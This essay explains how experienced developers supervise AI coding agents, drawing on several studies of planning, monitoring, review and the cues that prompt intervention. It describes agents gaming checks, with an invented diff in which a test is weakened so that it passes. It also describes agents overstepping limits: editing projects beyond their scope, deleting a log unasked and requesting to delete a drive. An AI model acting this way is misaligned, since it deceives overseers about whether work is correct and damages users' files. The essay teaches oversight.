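# How Experts Supervise AI Coding Agents, and How to Teach It

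## Coding agents, supervision and knowledge that goes unsaid

A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, is an AI system that plans and carries out programming work by reading files, editing code and running commands. The developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent writes the code, looks up most of the information it needs and makes a fair number of the decisions. Supervision is everything the developer does to direct, check and correct that work before, during and after the agent runs.

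As developers hand over more of the programming to agents, supervision takes up more of their job. People who supervise well have never put much of what makes them good at it into words, which makes the skill hard to teach or assess.

### One session, from prompt to acceptance

In an ordinary job, for example, a developer might want to let customers delete an invoice from their company's website, where small businesses write and store their invoices.

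The session starts with a prompt, a written request such as "add a delete button to the invoice page", which may also say which part of the program to change. The agent then reads the project's instruction file, if there is one. This file, often named AGENTS.md, gives the agent standing guidance, such as how to run the tests or which folders to leave alone. Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) note in *From Junior to Senior* that software projects now include such files to steer AI tools.

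Before it changes anything, the agent usually searches the project for the relevant code and draws up a plan, such as adding a button to the page, writing a function that removes the invoice, and writing a test. Some developers ask to see the plan and challenge it, and others let the agent go ahead. The agent then edits files, often several, and runs commands a developer would type, for instance to start the program or install a missing library. It also runs tests, which are small programs that execute a piece of the code and compare the result with the expected one. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, changes the code and tries again, and it can repeat this many times with nobody watching.

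At the end the developer gets a diff, the list of lines added, changed and removed. Part of it might look like this:

```diff
 function deleteInvoice(id) {
-  throw new Error("Deleting is not supported yet");
+  database.run("DELETE FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", id);
 }
```

The minus sign marks a removed line and the plus sign an added one. The new line erases the invoice with the given number from the database. It works, and a test that creates an invoice, deletes it and then checks that it is gone will pass. But nothing here checks that the invoice belongs to the person who clicked the button. Unless some other part of the program does that, any customer can erase any other customer's invoices.

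The developer now accepts the change into the shared version of the code, sends it back with a correction, repairs it by hand or throws it away. The saved prompts, agent actions, diffs, test runs and decisions from the session make up the work record. The diff is only a small part of this record, and it doesn't show approaches the agent tried and dropped or tests it never ran.

### Why supervision is more than accepting or rejecting

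Earlier coding assistants worked roughly like autocomplete on a phone, proposing the next line or two as the developer typed. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Work Behind Delegation* that early studies of these tools looked at how developers evaluated, accepted and modified individual suggestions. Such short suggestions are fairly easy to judge because the developer usually already has some idea of what the next line should be. With an agent, the developer may see the code for the first time in the diff, along with a dozen small decisions that nobody discussed.

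Feng and colleagues describe the programmer who works with an agent as primarily reviewing, approving or rejecting changes. That description fits the end of a session reasonably well but leaves out the earlier work. Park and colleagues watched 19 developers with three to 26 years of experience supervise agents on tasks from their own projects. One was fixing order bugs in a trading system, and another was moving a blog to a different database. Each developer had about 40 minutes, thought aloud while working, and then drew a diagram of how they had supervised the agent.

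The researchers started from Sheridan's five-stage framework for people who oversee autopilots and industrial robots. The supervisor plans (sets goals and limits), teaches (turns the plan into instructions), monitors, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the outcome. An intervention can lead to new instructions, and lessons from the outcome inform the next plan. These loops matter because effort at one stage changes how much work is left at another. A developer who writes in the prompt that only an invoice's owner may delete it has one less thing to look for in the diff. Judging a single autocomplete suggestion involves very little of this process.

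Sheridan's machines largely executed goals or instructions that people had specified, whereas a coding agent works out for itself how to reach the goal. That is why Park and colleagues thought the framework needed rebuilding. In the invoice example, nobody told the agent to erase the record for good. It could have marked the invoice as deleted and kept the data. The supervisor first has to notice that there was a choice at all, and only then can they ask whether the agent made the right one. (A 40-minute task is also short enough for a person to follow from beginning to end. Supervising an agent that runs overnight is probably a different experience, and these sessions give little direct evidence about it.)

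### Three kinds of unsaid knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge a person uses but has not stated, or cannot fully state. The idea comes from the chemist-turned-philosopher Michael Polanyi. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", a line quoted in the philosophical essay *Tacit knowledge* (2020). In the standard example, most people can recognize a friend's face in a crowd but would struggle to explain how.

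In a 1962 article in *Reviews of Modern Physics*, Polanyi proposed an explanation for this. People can describe what they attend to directly, but they are "uncertain, or entirely ignorant" of the things they merely rely on while attending to something else. For example, a reader attends to the meaning of a sentence and relies on the letters. A reader who stares at one letter loses the sentence's meaning, and Polanyi claimed that, in general, focusing wholly on one detail destroys its meaning. He also counted combining these details as part of tacit knowing, so an expert who listed every detail they rely on would still not have passed on the skill of combining them.

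This argument is philosophical, not experimental, but it fits code review rather well. A developer reading a diff focuses on whether the change is right, and relies on names, layout, length and many other cues to form that impression.

People also use the word "tacit" much more loosely. Feng and colleagues define tacit knowledge as knowledge difficult to articulate or transfer, and their examples range from the reasons behind a program's design to a sense of where to look when something breaks. But the reasons behind a design are often easy to state once somebody asks. For teaching, it helps to separate three cases.

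**Nobody has asked.** The developer in the invoice example might know that the company never really erases an invoice, because tax inspectors can demand old ones. This isn't in the instruction file because the question never came up. If someone asks whether an invoice may ever be deleted from the database, the developer can answer in one sentence, which can go into the file that afternoon. Feng and colleagues heard a real example when they interviewed five senior engineers for an hour each. One engineer described an endless loop in a web application that ran silently in front of real users because the underlying framework suppressed the error. The researchers then reproduced that silence by hiding the error messages in a debugging exercise for ten junior engineers.

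**It has become habit.** Suppose the same developer begins every review with the list of changed files and goes straight to any test the agent has edited, because an agent can make a test pass by weakening it. The developer once did this deliberately and now does it without thinking. When asked how they review code, they say "I read through the changes", which is true but doesn't tell a learner about the habit. Someone who watches the developer's screen for half an hour will probably notice it and can then ask what it is for.

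**Some knowledge is hard to put into words.** Polanyi's argument is about this kind. A developer reads a delete function that passes every test, but feels that the code is in the wrong place and that the program will be harder to change in six months. Pressed for a reason, they say it's "tangled", which a beginner can't apply to the next diff. Teaching this kind of knowledge may require shared practice, in which the expert and the learner judge many changes side by side and compare verdicts until the learner's start to match the expert's.

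The lines between these cases are blurry. Watching can show where an expert looks but not what they see there, so a habit may depend on a judgement the expert can't put into words. Because a trainer can't know in advance which case they are dealing with, it is sensible to start with what takes the least effort, by asking first, then watching, and keeping joint practice for what is left. Structured methods exist for both asking and watching. A trainer who treats all expertise as impossible to put into words will spend months of apprenticeship on facts that belong in an instruction file. If the trainer relies only on questions, the result will be a checklist and learners who still can't tell a good change from a bad one.

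### What agents can do in late 2026

This would matter less if agents no longer needed supervising, and they have become much more capable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it doubles about every 3.6 months.

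METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applies to the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours. Even at the correct horizon, the agent fails about half the time, and somebody has to notice when it does.

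Figures from inside AI companies look quite different. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code. The figure doesn't measure how much help each change needed.

OpenAI published its own numbers in November, in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished, without intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs and serves finished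 models. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise is not a reliable measure of how much the agents improved.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared the companies' data with projections from benchmarks, using a stricter standard of 80% success. One projection for September was 26.7 hours of human work, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. These figures are compatible with OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, because an agent can get nearly half of those tasks right and still reach 80% only on very short ones. Supervisors mostly care about the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time.

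Part of the gap probably exists because benchmarks can score only some kinds of work. METR's new tests also included work that calls for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on it than on coding. When the models were asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. A benchmark task also comes with a definition of success, while people in a company know some requirements that nobody wrote down, such as a rule about keeping invoices, and an agent can't follow those.

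### Where the supervisors come from

The people who now supervise coding agents well learned by writing code. Feng and colleagues studied 20 professional engineers, recruited through LinkedIn and personal referrals. The seniors had at least five years of full-time experience and steered the new tools with instincts they had formed before AI. The juniors had at most a year, and entered the profession when AI tools were already in use. The groups are small, but they did learn differently. A developer who once wiped a stranger's data with a careless delete function will, for the rest of their career, check that such code verifies who owns the data. If an agent writes a newcomer's delete functions, the newcomer may never make that mistake and so may never learn to look for that check.

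Feng and colleagues note that some companies are cutting junior jobs because they think AI can do them. Others are seeking "AI-native" recruits. It is unclear under either policy how the next experienced supervisors will develop their judgement. A company that wants experienced supervisors in ten years will need to question and observe the ones it has now, and then find a way for newcomers to learn through practice what can't be passed on that way.

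## What experienced developers do from plan to accepted change

Park and colleagues (September 2026) give the most detailed account of how developers supervise a coding agent from start to finish, dividing the work of their 19 developers into seven stages. Their account can be checked against two studies from 2025.

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers with three to 25 years of professional experience. Each worked for 45 minutes on a task of their own, such as debugging a production test suite or building a card game. The researchers also surveyed 99 developers found through AI-related projects on GitHub, so the survey leans towards enthusiasts. The observations and the survey took place between August and October 2025.

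For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 people who used agents at work at least once a week. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

All three teams chose participants for their experience, and none measured whether a participant's way of supervising led to better software. Huang and colleagues say that the habits they saw may not be the best ones. The studies can show a trainer what experienced developers do, but not which of those habits work.

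### Sheridan's five stages

Park and colleagues started from the five stages of Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT. The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with the office, where a supervisor gives general directions and the staff work out the details and report back. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) describe the same cycle of Plan, Teach (which they call "instruct"), Monitor, Intervene and Learn. Monitoring includes small adjustments while the machine runs, and intervening can mean stopping a task, starting another or taking over by hand.

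The cycle contains three loops that run at different speeds. Small adjustments during monitoring take effect almost immediately. Going from an intervention back to new instructions takes longer, and applying a lesson to the next plan takes the longest.

The functions can be divided differently. In an essay for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), Sheridan listed six instead of five, with diagnosing problems as a separate function.

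### How five stages became seven

After each participant finished coding, Park and colleagues explained Sheridan's framework, told the participant not to feel bound by it, and asked for a drawing of the participant's own workflow, with stages and arrows. Three researchers compared the drawings with the recordings. They had a first version of their framework after eight sessions and checked it against each of the remaining 11, which led them to drop one stage and add one loop. Sheridan's stages ended up as follows.

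| Sheridan's stage | What it became with a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Plan | Plan, which now includes the first instructions |
| Teach | Teach, but only for corrections |
| Monitor | Monitor (watching the agent run), Wait (leaving it to run) and Review (judging the finished work) |
| Intervene | A choice between Teach and Manual Fix |
| Learn | Update Assets |

The overlap with Sheridan's stages is weak evidence that developers naturally think in those terms, because the stages were explained to them first. People who have just heard about Plan, Teach and Monitor will probably draw a box called Plan. Some also borrowed the vocabulary. One backend developer said that "the planning itself was the teaching", which would be an odd thing to say without having just heard that teaching is a separate stage.

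The differences from Sheridan's framework are more believable, because participants had to depart from what they had just seen to draw Wait or to separate Review from Monitor. They did the coding before the explanation, so the framework can hardly have changed how they worked, though it may have changed how they described it. Park and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that future studies leave the framework out.

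Different questions do produce different stages. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked what people did before, during and after an agent's run, and arrived at four forms of oversight:

- A priori control means settings and standing instructions that limit the agent before it gets a task.
- Co-planning means working out the goal and approach together with the agent.
- Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and stepping in when needed.
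- Post hoc review means checking and correcting the result.

They call this structure a useful way to organize the findings, not an exact picture. It has no equivalent of Wait, and it puts corrections under review. It also puts standing instructions at the beginning of a task, while Park and colleagues put them at the end of the previous one. Still, both teams, like Huang and colleagues, found that a good deal of supervision happens before the agent writes any code.

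### Planning, and how much to hand over at once

In Plan, the developer decides what the agent should build, what it must leave alone and how to tell when the work is finished. An indie game developer in Park and colleagues' study usually wrote down the situation, the success criteria and the things to watch out for. Sheridan's operators then had to translate such a plan into commands for the machine. But a coding agent can act on the plan as written, so writing the plan also accomplishes Sheridan's first Teach step.

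Planning is also iterative. The developer drafts a plan, asks the agent or a second AI what is missing, and revises the plan until it matches what they want and is detailed enough for the agent to act on.

Developers differ on who should write the first draft of the plan. Of the 13 people Huang and colleagues watched, 11 were designing something new. Eight of those 11 wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft from the agent, and one asked the agent to polish a human draft. In the survey, 13 responses called agents suitable for high-level planning and 23 called them unsuitable. When the agent's plan kept missing the point, one of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees wrote the most important piece of code by hand and gave it to the agent to build on.

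Developers agreed more about handing over a little work at a time. Two developers in Huang and colleagues' study had plans of more than 70 steps, yet neither let the agent carry out more than six at once. The median participant gave the agent 1.8 steps per prompt. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees also cut tasks into small pieces, because a small piece touches fewer files and can be tested separately. It also leaves the agent fewer decisions to make without knowing the rest of the program. These numbers are from 2025. Agents can now handle much longer tasks, so a supervisor can probably hand over bigger pieces.

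Interviewees couldn't tell beforehand how much guidance a task would need, and they found themselves spelling out things that any colleague would take for granted, such as which programming language to use. One pointed out that it is hard to describe a complicated program clearly in the 15 seconds or so that people spend on a prompt.

Usage data suggest that people keep control of the planning. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, used an AI model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. These figures are rough because they depend on a model's reading of each transcript, and many of the users weren't software developers.

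### Watching, waiting and reviewing

Once the agent starts, the developer can monitor it by reading its reasoning, following its commands and file changes, and looking at early results. If something seems slightly off, they can send another prompt while the agent keeps working. If the problem is fundamental, they stop the agent and return to Plan. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees had given up on steering the agent mid-run because it never quite got back on track. He would instead stop it, improve the prompt and start again.

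The developer can also wait while the agent works. A graduate student in Park and colleagues' study used the time to plan and start another job, and a full-stack developer sometimes watched YouTube. Others went back and forth, like a backend developer who would read for a bit, do something else, and come back to stop the agent if the output looked really wrong. Sheridan's cycle has no waiting stage, although Sheridan and Hennessy described the supervisor's work as more intermittent than continuous.

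Review begins when the agent has finished. The developer reads the diff, runs tests or tries out the new feature, and often does several of these before being satisfied. One developer checked how many tests passed, then clicked around in the program trying to break it. Another, who planned carefully, said to look for "the gap between my intent and the result". That gap can arise because no plan covers everything and the agent guesses at the rest.

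How closely people read the code depends partly on how well they know the subject. Nine of Huang and colleagues' 13 participants checked every change the agent made, and all nine were working in their own field. Three others were on unfamiliar ground. They set the requirements and let the agent lead, without necessarily reading its code, but they kept a sceptical eye on its decisions and on the running program. Two of them refused to let it install extra software packages. (The thirteenth wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the existing program worked.)

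The paper's title is slightly overstated. Three of the 13 professionals went some way toward "vibing", or vibe coding, which means trusting the AI's code instead of reviewing it carefully.

How closely developers supervise an agent also depends on the stakes. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would ask in meetings exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype meant only for a demonstration.

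### Correcting the agent or fixing the code by hand

A developer who finds a problem during Review moves to either Teach or Manual Fix. In Teach, they send the agent a new prompt with the missing detail, the error or a different approach. They monitor or wait while the agent works, then review again. In Manual Fix, they edit the code themselves and go straight back to Review.

Of the nine people in Huang and colleagues' study who checked every change, five sent corrections back to the agent and four made them by hand. Both groups had later work in mind. One developer went through the agent to keep everything in the conversation, while another edited by hand, expecting this to save explaining everything again later. Nobody has tested which approach works better, and the answer may well depend on the tool.

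Speed is the most common argument for a manual fix. A developer repairing order bugs in a trading system told Park and colleagues that he could have asked the agent but was faster himself. Teach can also add review work. In Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, people felt they had to review all the code again after each correction, since the agent might have changed something elsewhere. A second full review is a lot of work for a misspelled label, but it is probably less work than fixing a mistake repeated across ten files by hand.

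Sheridan and Hennessy noted in 1984 that an operator who doesn't trust an automatic system spends extra time checking it. Beyond some point, the operator prefers to do the task without the computer and is more efficient that way.

Once the result is good enough, the developer accepts it and plans the next task, sometimes after an optional stage called Update Assets. This means writing down something for later tasks, for instance in the instruction file. Update Assets takes the place of Sheridan's Learn, but Learn was about the supervisor's own understanding. A developer who finds out that an agent tends to misjudge dates has learned something even without writing it down. None of the seven stages covers that, possibly because a recording shows changes to a file but not changes in someone's judgement. Anyone using the seven stages as a syllabus should put Learn back in.

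### A small task through all seven stages

Suppose the company with the invoicing website wants customers to be able to download a month's invoices as a spreadsheet for their accountant. (The example is invented.)

The developer starts in Plan with a few lines telling the agent that customers keep emailing support to ask for this file. The January file should contain all the logged-in customer's January invoices and nobody else's, one per row, and the developer tells the agent not to install new libraries. Before allowing any code, the developer asks to see the agent's plan and notices that it selects invoices by when someone entered them into the system. Accountants go by the date printed on the invoice, and people often enter invoices days late. The developer corrects that line, reads the plan once more and lets the agent begin.

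The developer monitors the agent for the first minute. The agent starts tidying unrelated code on the invoice page, so the developer sends a message telling it to add the button and leave the rest alone. The agent carries on. If it had started changing how the database stores invoices, stopping it and going back to Plan would have been better. Next the agent runs the full set of tests, which takes six minutes. The developer plans another task while waiting.

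All the tests pass. In Review, the developer reads the diff, sees that the new code does check which customer is asking, and opens a downloaded file in a spreadsheet program. One row is wrong. The client "Smith, Jones & Co" has spilled over into a second column, because of this line:

```diff
+  return row.join(",");
```

The file format uses commas to separate columns, and the code treats the comma in the client's name as another separator. The developer is partly to blame, since an ordinary spreadsheet library would have handled this. The button also reads "Export CSV data", which most customers won't understand.

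The developer uses Teach for the comma problem, explaining to the agent that names can contain commas and quotation marks and asking for a fix and a test with such a name. When the agent is done, the developer rereads the whole diff, not just the corrected line. The developer uses Manual Fix for the button, because typing "Download spreadsheet" into the code takes less time than asking the agent to do it. After a last look at the page, the developer accepts the change.

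The last step is Update Assets, in which the developer adds a sentence to the instruction file saying that monthly reports go by the date printed on the invoice. This information wasn't available to the agent, and the next report will need it too. The comma problem doesn't need a sentence because the new test will catch it.

### What developers discuss on Reddit

Nineteen people are too few to show how common any of this is, so Park and colleagues also looked at what developers write online. They collected posts from 17 May to 17 August 2026 from three Reddit forums. Two are about particular coding agents, and the third admits only developers with at least three years of experience. An AI model marked passages about supervision, and the researchers kept the 102 threads with the most such passages, which had 12,912 comments in total. They then read a random sample of 30 threads themselves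 and sorted 1,114 excerpts by stage.

| Stage | Excerpts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 366 | 33% |
| Update Assets | 230 | 21% |
| Plan | 204 | 18% |
| Teach | 127 | 11% |
| Wait | 74 | 7% |
| Monitor | 73 | 7% |
| Manual Fix | 40 | 4% |

These numbers reflect what people think is worth writing about, which may have little to do with how they spend their workday. For example, people readily post elaborate instruction files but rarely mention changing a label by hand. Only six of the 102 threads came from the forum for experienced developers. The researchers also sorted excerpts into seven stages they already had, so they were unlikely to notice if a stage was missing.

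The discussions are more useful for showing what keeps supervisors busy. Park and colleagues found three demands that came up at several stages.

Developers tried to keep the agent on the intended task by setting limits in the plan, watching for new criteria it invented along the way, and checking the result for work nobody had asked for. Correcting the agent could make it drift further. In long sessions, one developer saw the agent build on its own earlier assumptions with each new fix.

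Developers also had to judge the code by more than whether it worked. They complained about agents writing repetitive or overly defensive code even with good tests, and they looked for duplicated and unused code.

The remaining demand is to keep understanding a program that the agent is writing. Some developers read along while the agent worked. One regularly rewrote a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head" rather than to save time.

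Developers coped with this in three ways. Many put more effort into the plan. They listed what the agent must not do, named the files it could change, or wrote a one-line definition of "done" before the agent started. Some had two AI models criticize each other's plans. One person said that good plans let agents run for days without interruption, but nobody checked such claims. Park and colleagues list whether more planning reduces later corrections as an open question.

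Some developers also gave part of the supervision to other agents. Some had models from different companies review each other's code, on the theory that they would miss different problems. Others ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity, because a reviewer asked to cover everything tended to give generic advice. One had built a relay that passed messages between two agents and, if anything odd happened, froze and alerted the developer.

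Developers also turned corrections they kept repeating into lasting instructions and automated checks.

A developer who leaves review to an agent has less work but also knows less about the code. Several people kept jobs that an agent could have done because they wanted to keep knowing the code.

### Do experienced supervisors watch the agent work?

The studies seem to disagree about how much developers monitor an agent while it works. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees rarely monitored one in real time. Most never sought out its reasoning, and the few who did only skimmed it. Huang and colleagues report that all 13 participants oversaw the agent both while it planned and while it wrote code. Park and colleagues treat Monitor as a separate stage, but they don't say how many people did it or for how long.

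Part of the gap comes from different definitions. Huang and colleagues count reading diffs and running tests as overseeing the agent, while Dhanorkar and colleagues would call that post hoc review. Only four of the 13 followed the agent's thinking while it worked. That is still more than the interviews suggest, but the gap is much smaller than it looked.

The studies' dates don't explain the remaining difference. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and the observations between August and October, with largely the same tools. The tools changed later. Claude Code used to ask permission for many actions, which kept people near the screen. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approved 97% of these requests, and the company has since turned them off by default on several of its plans. If anything, this should mean less watching in 2026, yet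 Park and colleagues still found people watching.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that task size explains this. On production software, their interviewees mostly gave agents jobs that took between a few dozen seconds and a minute, so there was little to watch. This is plausible but can't be the full explanation, because Huang and colleagues' participants also worked in small steps. Of the four who followed the agent's thinking, two gave it more work per prompt than most (5.0 and 3.0 steps on average). The other two gave it 1.8 and 1.6 steps, which is about the median or below, and both were working outside their own field. Being unsure of the subject may be as good a reason to watch as a long task. One engineer in the interviews is also a counterexample, since his agents ran for 15 to 20 minutes at a time and he said he didn't care what they did in between.

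Watching probably drops again when tasks are very long, because people don't want to sit through them. Park and colleagues' participants tended to walk away when the agent could keep going without them. If watching does drop, people watch mostly when a run lasts several minutes, but no study has tested this.

A study's method seems to matter more than its date or the size of the task. Huang and colleagues and Park and colleagues asked people to think aloud with a researcher on the call. This may have led people to watch the agent more closely, since its work was the obvious thing to talk about. Park and colleagues concede that being observed may have changed how people worked. Interviews probably understate monitoring, because people forget a two-second glance at the screen or don't think of it as monitoring.

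Usage logs avoid both problems. In figures Anthropic published in February 2026, Claude Code users with about ten sessions behind them interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between prompts), while experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. Over the same range of experience, the share of sessions in which users let the agent act without approving each step rose from about 20% to over 40%. People rarely interrupt an agent without looking at what it is doing, so some experienced users evidently watch it at least occasionally, even with no researcher present.

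The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The difference is only four percentage points, but the rate nearly doubles. Part of the increase may come from how the tool works, since a person who no longer approves each step has to interrupt the agent to stop it. The logs also don't record how often someone watched and saw no reason to step in.

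Experts will probably watch the agent more closely when learners are observing them than when they work alone, so a demonstration may not show how they usually supervise.

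## The cues and shortcuts that guide expert attention

A supervisor must know what to look for to get anything useful from a two-second glance at a running agent or from an 800-line diff. Experienced supervisors examine some parts of the agent's work closely and skim or skip the rest, and they seldom explain how they choose.

Supervisors rely partly on cues, which are signs in the agent's behaviour or output that make them look closer, stop the agent or take over. They also use shortcuts, quick rules that replace a full check, such as treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct. Researchers have recorded a fair number of both, but have hardly ever measured how often they mislead people.

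### What developers read and what they skip

For *Sharp Tools* (2025), Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues watched 19 Microsoft developers work with an agent for about an hour each in early 2025. The developers worked on 33 open issues (reported bugs and requested features) in open-source projects they had contributed to before. They used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only three had used Cursor before. The researchers asked them to think aloud and to use the agent for everything except small manual changes. They then labelled each developer's actions in the recordings, such as reading a diff or stopping the agent.

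Cursor gave the developers a live trace of the agent's steps, a diff, and usually a written explanation at the end. When the agent changed code, the developers followed its steps live 95% of the time. They then checked the diff after 67% of these responses, but read the explanation after only 31%. The three developers who already knew Cursor read explanations less often than the others (18% against 35%), but checked diffs about as often.

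This preference makes sense because the explanation is only the agent's account of its changes, which the diff shows directly. Several participants also found the explanations far too long. One missed a documentation link in a wordy answer and searched the web for it.

Skipping explanations did no visible harm. The three people with Cursor experience resolved three of their four issues, while the others resolved 13 of 25. These counts exclude four issues that people dropped for outside reasons. Four issues are far too few to show that explanations are safe to skip, but they at least suggest that a learner who reads every word isn't necessarily supervising better.

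### Signs that something is off

In the same recordings, the agent had started a project's tests, and they seemed to be taking a long time. One of the three developers who knew Cursor took this as a cue and concluded, from experience with the project, that the tests were failing. Without stopping the agent or telling it this, the developer began working on the problem by hand before the agent detected the failure.

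Kumar and colleagues present this as tacit knowledge that the developer was unable to communicate. I would put it less strongly, since the developer could easily have typed "this is taking too long, so the tests are probably failing" and apparently chose not to. Telling the agent in advance is harder, because a developer who knows a project well has hundreds of such expectations and notices most of them only when something violates them.

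Permission requests also provide cues. An agent may ask before it runs a command, changes a file or opens something outside the project. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about such requests between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more. The list below combines their findings with the Cursor recordings and the Microsoft interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues.

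| Cue | What supervisors take it to mean | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| A run or command takes unusually long | The agent has drifted off the task, or the tests are failing | Dhanorkar and colleagues; Kumar and colleagues |
| The conversation has become very long | The agent is losing track of what it was asked to do | Dhanorkar and colleagues |
| The agent makes many changes in one go | The supervisor can no longer tell what changed and where | Kumar and colleagues |
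| The agent does work outside the agreed scope | It has misread the request or gone beyond it | Kumar and colleagues; Salerno and colleagues |
| A permission request doesn't fit the task | The agent may be heading somewhere else | Salerno and colleagues |
| A command deletes files or needs administrator rights | A mistake would be hard to undo | Salerno and colleagues |
| The agent reports a change but doesn't show it | The report may be wrong | Salerno and colleagues |
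| An explanation contradicts an earlier one, or a comment from someone who knows the project | The agent may not understand the problem | Kumar and colleagues |

One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues noticed problems in long conversations after 30 minutes or an hour with the same agent: "It starts doing random things." The developer blamed the amount of material the agent had accumulated by then.

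The evidence on large changes is mostly about the number of actions the agent takes, such as edits or terminal commands. Participants in the Cursor study stopped the agent early in 39% of responses with more than three actions, but in only 9% of those with three or fewer. This doesn't show that large diffs contain more mistakes, because nobody compared the number of lines changed, and a run with more actions gives people more time to stop it. One participant felt uneasy about edits they couldn't keep track of.

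Terminal commands made people nervous too, with some reason. One developer was reading a test log when the agent ran new tests unasked, which deleted the log. Another abandoned an issue after a long series of commands corrupted the setup. Kumar and colleagues report that people were more likely to stop the agent when it used the terminal (61% with commands, 21% without). But these rates can't apply to all runs, because participants stopped only 11% of runs overall.

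The agent often worked outside the agreed scope, changing code after 38% of the prompts that didn't ask for code changes. Sometimes this was welcome, and one participant was pleased that the agent had anticipated the next step. Unwelcome changes still happened in 2026, with much better models. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects as well. The agent had permission to do this, so a permission system alone wouldn't have flagged it.

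Some cues in the table, such as a contradictory explanation, suggest that the agent has made a mistake, though possibly a minor one. Others signal that a mistake would do serious harm, as when the agent asks to delete a folder, even though the request may be sensible. Learners should distinguish the two kinds because they call for different responses. The supervisor should read the agent's work when it is likely to be wrong, but a backup may help more than further reading when the potential harm is serious. One interviewee, whose agent once asked to delete the entire C drive, now asks why anything needs deleting, prefers to delete things personally, and keeps backups.

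None of the three studies counted false alarms. A long run may only mean that the project has slow tests, and a supervisor who stops every long run will throw away a lot of good work.

### Four shortcuts for reviewing finished work

Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that developers used when reviewing an agent's finished work. At first, one researcher considered the shortcuts risky, while the other saw them as ways of coping with too much code. They eventually agreed that the shortcuts were imperfect but necessary for a good enough review. That seems fair, but they didn't measure how often each shortcut fails, so the discussion of failures below is partly inferred from how the shortcuts work.

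The first shortcut is to treat the agent's plan as a reliable description of what it did. A plan might be one page long and the resulting code 30 pages, so this saves a lot of reading. The engineer who didn't care what his agents did in between checked the plan and objected to anything he disliked. Another wrote a series of documents, from product requirements down to individual tasks, so that the agent could "blindly follow" them.

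This works if the agent keeps to the plan and the plan covers everything important. Suppose the plan for the invoicing website says "check that the customer owns the invoice, then delete it". The agent might hide the delete button from everyone but the owner, yet leave the delete function open to anyone who calls it directly. The plan would still look fine, so to find the mistake, the supervisor has to find the code that carries out each step. A departure from the plan is easier to spot when the agent changes a file the plan never mentioned.

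Developers also treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Reading test results takes seconds, and a failed test shows which part of the code needs attention. One interviewee said that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured exactly what the product was supposed to do.

The condition is very demanding, and several interviewees knew that the shortcut is only as good as the tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite earlier research that found agent-written fixes which passed their tests and still didn't work. A test can miss the important case, or the agent can write code and tests that share the same misunderstanding. It can also weaken an existing test, as in this invented example:

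```diff
-  expect(invoiceExists(id)).toBe(false);
+  expect(response.status).toBe(200);
```

The old line in the test checked that the invoice was gone, but the new one checks only that the website returned "OK", which it could do without deleting anything. The results page shows a pass either way, so the failure is visible only in the test file's diff or, later, when a customer finds that an invoice they tried to delete is still there.

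The third shortcut is eyeballing, which means skimming the code, the agent's reasoning or its summary for anything odd. One developer looked through all the method signatures (the lines that name each method and list its inputs) before sharing any code, and asked whether the program needed each method. This takes a few minutes and is a decent way to find surplus code.

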